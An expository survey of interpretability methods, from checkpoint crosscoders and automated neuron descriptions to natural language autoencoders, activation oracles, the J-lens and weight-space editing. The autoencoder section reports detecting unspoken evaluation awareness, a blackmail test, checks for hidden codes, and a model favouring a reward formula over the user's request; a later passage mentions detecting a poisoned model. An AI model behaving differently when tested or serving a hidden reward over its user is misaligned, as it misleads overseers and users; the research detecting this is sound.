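Large language models learn thousands of things at once, so recent studies follow many features instead of one known circuit. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features, on three checkpoints of Pythia 1B. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement, then calculated how much of the total effect came at each checkpoint:

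| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical classes replaced features for particular word fragments. Accuracy had already passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features that produced it kept changing, which the test score alone would not have shown.

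A similar comparison can show what a particular kind of training does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on 13 checkpoints of a small Qwen model that was being rewarded for correct answers in mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and most of those that grew stronger concerned layout, such as the start of a new step. Adding their directions to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% after training. This score counts only correct answers in a set format. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, although it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers trained the model for another 2,000 steps.

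Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two other Pythia models (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026). Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Of the 51 features that persisted through most checkpoints in the smaller model, 37 were present by the end of that first 1%.

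Removing the 51 features together raised the loss by 0.90. Removing 49 similar features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57, though the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. When the researchers removed features one at a time, broad features seemed no more important than narrow ones, so this is another case where joint effects don't show up in individual tests.

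### Following interactions

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, followed combinations directly. For two parts of an input, A and B, the basic form of their measure is:

interaction = output(A and B) − output(A) − output(B) + output(neither)

If the output is 5 with both parts of the input, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. For n parts, the calculation covers all 2^n subsets, so the researchers replaced the parts of the input with ten principal components of the activity in a middle layer, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. They used the same ten components at every checkpoint.

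For each input, they sorted the 100 strongest interactions by how they changed during training:

| Change during training | ResNet-20, handwritten digits | ResNet-18, photographs in 200 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Grew steadily | 49.6 | 4.0 |
| Grew, then shrank | 18.2 | 39.0 |
| Shrank from the start | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Reversed its effect | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Fluctuated | 1.6 | 16.2 |

On the harder task, the network abandoned or reversed much more of what it had learned. Interactions among many components usually fluctuated or faded. But Ren and colleagues warn that these interactions do not necessarily correspond to meaningful concepts, and ten components may be far too few for a large language model.

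### Matching, cost and explanation

Claims that a feature appeared or vanished depend on how researchers match features between checkpoints. Paulo and Belrose found, on one of the models that Stecher and colleagues used, that two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same activations. Some features may therefore seem to appear or vanish only because the autoencoder was retrained. Stecher and colleagues counted two features as the same if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.5, and repeated the analysis from a different random start as a check. Bayazit and colleagues and Du and colleagues avoided matching by using one list of features shared across checkpoints, but such a list may leave out a feature that existed only briefly.

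Storage and computing time also grow with the number of checkpoints. Recording GPT-2 XL on a million tokens at each of 100 checkpoints would take about 61 terabytes. Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 12 hours on one graphics processor to compare three checkpoints at a single layer of a model with a billion weights, and they expect difficulties with models above 7 billion weights.

Knowing when a circuit forms does not explain how it works. Nanda and colleagues could track the rotation circuit only because they had already worked it out in the finished network, so their method could not have detected an unfamiliar circuit while it was forming. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes general measures that detect hidden progress without analysing the task, but they reveal less about what the network is learning. In very simple cases, theory can partly explain how a circuit forms. Muşat,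 Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that three dimensions of the weights account for the appearance of an induction head in a minimal transformer, and that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the input length.

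## How well can AI describe neurons and features one by one?

Circuit tracing and checkpoint comparisons both produce lists of neurons or features, and someone still has to work out what each one responds to. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Later projects have changed almost every detail of the method, but most keep its three steps.

### Explain, simulate, score

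The first step is to find text that activates the neuron and have an AI model describe the neuron from that text. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation at every token, and wrote a short description.

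In the second step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The program averaged the possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each one, so if GPT-4 gave 8 and 10 a probability of 50% each, the prediction was 9.

The third step compares the predictions, s, with the real activations, a. The score is their correlation, where ā and s̄ are the averages:

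score = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (s − s̄)² )

Suppose a neuron responds to young animals, and the test text is "The kitten and the cat slept":

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "young animals" | Predicted from "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitten | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column averages 2. The description "young animals" scores 72 / √(80 × 66) = 0.99, and "animals" scores 48 / √(80 × 48) = 0.77. If the text were "The kitten slept", both descriptions would score 1, because nothing in it would show that "animals" is too broad.

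OpenAI also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain. The program replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the average)

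A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. Computing this score takes extra runs of the model, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### The results for GPT-2 XL

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes that the average score was only 0.15, and scores fell in deeper layers. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variance in the activations.

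OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons and said that most of these were not very interesting. The often-quoted figure of 1.7% is based on a lower threshold. It refers to the 5,203 neurons whose descriptions explained more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation of about 0.71. This is consistent with Atkinson and Feucht's notes, in which a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons.

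GPT-4's descriptions account for some of the low scores. Descriptions written by people scored higher, though still poorly, and GPT-4's scores rose when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing their activations. Lee and colleagues changed the prompt format, giving the model the plain text and a list of the most strongly activating tokens instead of a number after every token. The weaker GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, with less than half as much text to process. GPT-4 scored about 0.12 with either format.

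OpenAI also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. Its program wrote a description of a random direction, adjusted the direction to better match the predictions based on that description, and repeated both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. But a program that searches for easily described directions will tend to find them whether or not the network uses them, so the higher scores are weak evidence about how the network works.

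### Training a model to write descriptions

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, activated in one direction for the eastern United States and in the other for places in the Pacific Northwest.

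For each pole, a version of GPT-4o-mini drafted 25 descriptions from 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts. A smaller model, trained to predict activations, scored the drafts, and the program kept the best one. The scores could differ greatly. For one neuron in the last layer, a draft about technical terms scored 0.01, while a draft describing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

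Choi and colleagues also trained the writing model on the best drafts from an earlier round. Without this training, the model would have needed about 150 drafts to match the score it reached with 50.

A human expert also described 100 random neurons. The expert could see the score and revise, but the AI-written descriptions still scored higher, averaging 0.61 to the expert's 0.55. The scoring model had learned from AI-written descriptions, which may have given the AI an advantage. When an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion weights made the predictions instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the AI and 0.34 for the expert. The AI's lead therefore seems real, but the scores depend heavily on which model makes the predictions.

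This also makes it hard to measure progress since 2023. The 0.61 score and OpenAI's 0.15 come from different language models and different scoring models. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, while OpenAI used 5 of each.

### Weak activations and second meanings

Both projects based their descriptions on the texts that activate a neuron most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect is missed by looking only at top activations in ResNet-50, an image model. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph. The 15 photographs that activated a neuron most, the number that one earlier method examined, accounted for 0.258% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

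Their total includes both helpful and harmful changes, so many tiny changes can add up to a large share. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a language model have most of their influence at the two extremes of their activation range. But even the highest 3% of activations in a collection of ten billion tokens covers 300 million tokens, so a description based on 20 excerpts samples almost none of them.

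Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Another AI model can estimate P, the probability that the image contains the concept. A program chooses up to ten concepts and sets their weights to match the neuron's whole range of activations. One neuron's formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Images of snow and skiing activated this neuron most strongly, but dog-like animals also activated it more weakly, which someone looking only at the top images would miss. Replacing neurons' activations with predictions from these formulas gave ablation scores more than three times as high as earlier methods did.

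Like a linear probe, a weighted sum can't express a rule such as "a dog, but only in snow" unless the list includes that combination as its own concept.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a separate description for each of a neuron's meanings. One AI agent lists everything that might activate the neuron, a second breaks the list into simple conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A fourth then rewrites each group's description several times, using the score as feedback.

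NeuronScope found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts partly reflect its instructions, which tell the first agent to keep every plausible cue and the second to split them up. They don't contradict the lower numbers of modes that Tigges and colleagues counted, because NeuronScope groups texts by meaning rather than by the neuron's connections.

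The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 18 of Gemma, for example, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The improvement levelled off after about five rounds. The main comparison is with the same system without the rewriting step, so it shows that feedback helps but not how much the separate descriptions contribute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may make the method impractical to apply to every neuron of a very large model.

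### Letting an agent experiment

Recorded examples aren't always enough to tell what a neuron responds to. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, it might be responding to the dogs, the grass or the combination. An AI agent can test these explanations by making new images.

Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early agent of this kind for image models. It gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, a question about a neuron and a set of tools. The agent can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate a new image from a written prompt, or edit an image, for example by removing grass. It then checks the neuron's activation and plans another experiment.

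To check MAIA against known answers, its creators built artificial neurons that respond to chosen concepts. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to those from an older, one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. Real neurons may be harder to describe, because they may not have a short description. Tigges and colleagues used agents that run similar experiments on the neurons of a language model.

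### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which they put at about 1,700 in total. For each of the 300, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the description, and they searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron.

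On average, the neurons fired for only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered half of the text that made the neurons fire. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday". Another, described as responding to "most" and words of comparison, fired in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". Huang and colleagues used a strict standard, counting any activation above zero as firing. But that standard can't explain why neurons didn't fire for words that fit their descriptions.

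Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of the new test, so it was useless for telling better descriptions from worse ones. Huang and colleagues explain this with an imaginary neuron that fires for "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five top excerpts, which need not contain "2001", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake would almost always go unnoticed.

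EleutherAI, a research group, makes a similar point about a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word stop" predicts the top excerpts well, and random excerpts rarely contain the word, so omitting the condition barely lowers the score.

Human ratings don't settle whether a description is accurate. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team rated GPT-4's descriptions of fairly interpretable neurons, and those in OpenAI's original format averaged 4.37 out of 5. Descriptions of the same type of neuron had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The model that predicted activations from the descriptions was weaker than GPT-4, which may account for part of the gap. But Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Top Activations* that human evaluations usually cover only the inputs with the highest activations, so people may be approving descriptions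 that fail on other inputs.

### Different scores reward different descriptions

Simulation is also slow, because a model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes five scores for sparse autoencoder features that take less computation. In detection, an AI model reads a description and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words activate the feature.

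Another way to test a description is to write new text based on it and run that text through the network. A method called SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht also cover, scores the description by how much higher the average activation is on this text than on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. In a test with artificial modules whose correct descriptions were known, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the reference text.

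The neuron for young animals shows how these scores can disagree. Given the description "animals", an AI model would do well at detection against random passages, just as it would with a vague description of the Colorado neuron. It would do worse if asked to write new text, since many of its sentences would be about horses and cats, which barely activate the neuron. The description "kittens" would score well on this test because every new sentence would activate the neuron strongly, but it would miss puppies and foals.

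A researcher who wants to find every text that activates a neuron needs a score that penalises missed cases, while someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by adjusting the neuron needs one that penalises false alarms (precision). Choi and colleagues found that precision mattered most for this second use when they tried out their descriptions. They also found "Bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

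### What makes a neuron fire and what it does

All the scores above, except the ablation score, test only whether a description matches when a neuron fires, not whether it captures the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases. The automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron also leaves out the neuron's effect on the output.

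An output-side description starts from the neuron's output weights, d. The final layer has a list of weights, u, for each token in the vocabulary, so a neuron's direct effect on a token's score is approximately:

change in score = activation × (d · u)

A program can calculate d · u for every token and list the tokens that the neuron promotes most. EleutherAI includes such lists in the prompt for the model that writes the description, so that it can consider both the neuron's inputs and its outputs. For example, a feature that responds to phrases about bidding and competition but promotes words about battles could be labelled "competition" for its inputs or "war" for its outputs. The list covers only the direct path to the output, so it is least useful for neurons in early layers, whose effects mostly pass through later layers.

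Descriptions of a feature's effect on output need separate tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses five scores. One of them, intervention scoring, changes a feature's strength and measures how well a description explains the resulting change in output. This score revealed explanations for some features that the input-based scores had missed. Oikarinen and colleagues regard rigorous testing of output-side descriptions as an open problem.

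Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL with high-scoring descriptions affect behaviour as those descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could use a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions implied. This may be because single neurons have little effect, even when their descriptions are correct. If a model stores the year across many neurons, changing one of them will rarely change the answer.

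Another of their experiments fits that explanation. They trained probes to detect the concept in a description and scored them on a combination of precision and coverage. Probes using one neuron scored 0.60 when the neuron had that description and 0.29 when it was chosen at random. Probes using 16 neurons scored 0.73 with the neurons whose descriptions were most similar and 0.69 with random ones. Descriptions were a good guide for choosing a single neuron, but choosing 16 by description was barely better than choosing them at random.

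### Whether a sentence is the right format

Descriptions in ordinary language are often too vague to test precisely. Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Reasonable readers could disagree, and would then score the same description differently. They suggest that a programming language might be better for stating exactly when a neuron fires, although fewer people could read the result.

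Different AI models can also describe the same neuron very differently. On Neuronpedia, a website that collects such descriptions, GPT-4 Turbo described a neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model as responding to names of people or places, while GPT-5 described it as responding to a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals. The first description may cover the basketball player in broader terms, but the site lists no score for either description.

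OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons may have no short description, either because their behaviour is too complicated or because they represent something people have no word for. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is poor or that the neuron is hard to describe. The score also doesn't show how the network produces the activation. OpenAI expected that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only record a correlation.

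### What it costs to describe every neuron

Choi and colleagues' human expert took about 3.6 minutes to describe one pole of one neuron. At that rate, describing both poles of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work. Describing them automatically cost $21,125, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. At the same price per neuron, a model with ten times as many neurons would cost about $211,000 to describe, which is well within the budget of a large AI company.

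The cost grows in proportion to the number of neurons only because each neuron is described separately. The same model has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so describing every pair at 4.6 cents each would cost about $4.8 billion. Describing every group of three at the same price would cost about $740 trillion. Cheaper AI models would lower these figures, but doubling the number of neurons would still multiply the cost of describing pairs by about four and groups of three by about eight.

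Accurate descriptions of single neurons would include some combinations of earlier neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to French text, another to quotations, and a later neuron fires when exactly one of the two is active. A perfect description of the later neuron would be "French text or quotations, but not French quotations". But the excerpts that activate it most would contain either unquoted French text or quotations in other languages, and random excerpts would rarely include a French quotation. An AI model given these excerpts would probably leave out the exception, which is the part that depends on the two neurons jointly.

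Other combinations, such as Nanda's pointed objects and socks, may have no neuron of their own to describe, because the contributions combine only in the residual stream.

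## Can AI read a whole activation pattern, or run the investigation itself?

An AI model can also take the residual stream as its input. The stream already sums the neurons' contributions, so a model that could describe the stream in words would capture their joint effect without testing combinations of neurons.

### Turning an activation into words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for reading a whole activation pattern. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is ordinary text instead of a list of features. It uses three copies of one language model.

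The first copy is the model under study. It processes a text, and a program saves h, the residual stream at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to write a description, with h in place of one token's embedding. Its input doesn't include the text that h came from. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.

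The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to work out the original numbers. It contains only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a set of learned weights that turns its activity at the last token into a guess, h′. Training tries to reduce the average of:

error = |h − h′|²

The reconstructor can learn through ordinary gradients. Gradients can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a low error. If one description of h leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

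The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

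The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error / average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. Training on summaries brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

### What the descriptions revealed

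The most useful descriptions pointed to things nobody had thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

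The researchers also tested whether a description captures something that affects the output. They reused the verse ending in "grab it", for which an earlier Claude model had planned the rhyme "rabbit". The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the residual stream. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect.

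Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more informative. In it, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention any particular answer. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

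They used the same method to look for evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

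### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing a true statement from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to be used to check individual statements.

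With more training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same. A wrong name may barely affect reconstruction if it suggests the right subject, because the reconstructor only has to produce numbers close to h.

Researchers can easily catch errors about the text by reading it, but errors about what the model is computing are harder to catch and may occur at a different rate.

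The method is also limited by the computation it requires. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a million-token recording at a single layer would produce about 500 million tokens of text. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

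### Asking questions about an activation

Other researchers train models to answer specific questions about activations. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the training examples come from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For example, if the instruction is to talk about paradoxes in quantum mechanics, researchers can save activations from the conversation and train the model to answer "paradoxes in quantum mechanics" when asked what the assistant will discuss.

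In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models called activation oracles on a wider range of tasks and tested them on very different material. Adding yes-or-no questions and prediction of the surrounding text to the training consistently improved the results. An oracle could reveal a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say.

A direct question is convenient when researchers know what they want to find out, but it can suggest an answer. If they ask whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian, an oracle can answer yes because the question makes that plausible. An unprompted mention of Russian from a natural language autoencoder is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle invented a marketing reason for a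 code name that appeared in a conversation about bypassing electronic locks.

Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. For example, an oracle could recover "my husband and I" and conclude that the user is married. The answer would be right, but it wouldn't show that the model under study had drawn that conclusion. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness, since their descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word.

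### Which words an activation makes more likely

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second language model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Shone and Dunlap used it to interpret neurons' output weights, and it can also be applied to the whole residual stream.

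The lens measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the words the model might produce now or later. In a single text, that effect depends heavily on the wording. A direction might raise the score of "spider" by 3 in one text, 2 in a second and 1 in a third. The lens uses the average, 2, to capture what the direction does in general. In full, the calculation is:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

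word scores = U × norm(J × h)

J is a grid of numbers that estimates how a change at this layer affects the final stream. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts, and over the current and all later positions in each. For GPT-2 XL, J would have 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U contains the weights that turn the final stream into a score for each token. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies U directly, which works well only in the later layers.

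The lens produces a ranked list of words for each activation. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at progressively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Swapping one concept for another

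The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the stream. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them in an activation. If the activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying the spider, a swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

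Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction just contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap can change the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

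### What lies outside the J-space

At any token, only a few of these directions are strongly active. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

That small part had a large effect on the answers. The researchers made a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder, and used each for swaps on 90 prompts:

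| What the researchers swapped | Share of the probe's variance | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | not applicable | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | about 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

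The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the theory by contrasting the thoughts people can describe with the brain activity that adjusts their posture without their noticing. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

Much of what the model does seems not to depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, swapping the number of characters in a line changed the length the model reported when asked, but not where it broke the next line. A researcher who watched only the J-space would miss the computations behind the fluent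 Spanish and the line breaks.

The lens also gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that a single token can name. Because it relies on average effects, it could miss a combination that matters only in rare texts.

### Reading and repairing weights

All these methods need activations, so they cover only texts that someone has run through the model. The weights determine the activations for every possible text, so an AI that understood the weights could in principle find behaviour that no recording contains. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work with weights directly.

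Astra received the weights of a small network as a printed list of numbers and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, worked out that the network had learned to play the video game Pong. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) adds that Astra named the games for all four networks in this test without a list of candidates. Astra also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and got stuck. It changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

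Their best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. The Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) ("Like gene editing for neural networks") reports that Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

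Before the repair, only about 7% of the answers finished within the limit of 32,768 tokens, so the score could hardly have been much higher. Afterwards, 66.9% finished. The edit therefore mainly let the model finish its answers rather than making it better at mathematics. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, brought no significant improvement.

Besides reading, Astra used Python and up to 50 forward passes of the model to make this repair. The repair's success doesn't prove that Astra found the only cause of the looping, or even the main one. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reduced the same looping with a different edit, which gradient descent found in nine minutes on one graphics processor. That edit changed weights in the first three layers and left the activity along Astra's direction almost unchanged. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Astra's edit rarely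 ended the loops.

### A map of the game without all its rules

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the game in all 12 attempts, three for each network. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so the models were using the arrangement of the weights.

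Most of the useful information was in the first layer. Each game network receives a 10 × 10 grid with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If an object never appears in some square during training, the weights for that input barely change. The first layer's weights therefore map where things appear, and a person can see Pong's paddle in a simple heatmap of them. Unlike these inputs, the numbers in a language model's residual stream aren't labeled with what they represent.

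To test whether Astra could read more than the map, the team trained networks on three other games. In one, moles pop out of nine holes, and the player has to stand on a mole and choose "do nothing" to hit it. Astra identified all nine holes and named the game Whac-A-Mole each time, but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement well, but called the game Frogger all three times and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. The third game was a shooter, and Astra identified "up" and "down" as the actions that fire shots in one of three attempts.

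Astra also identified a poisoned language model in all 10 runs, but never found the phrase that triggered the planted behaviour.

Results on other small networks are mixed. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) reports that the game was identified correctly in 34 of 36 cases, but repairs succeeded in only 4 of 18. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools but did worse on networks of 3,457 weights. The Pong network was larger, at 17,253 weights, so recognising a familiar game seems much easier than working out exactly what a network computes. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 400,000 times as many weights as the Pong network.

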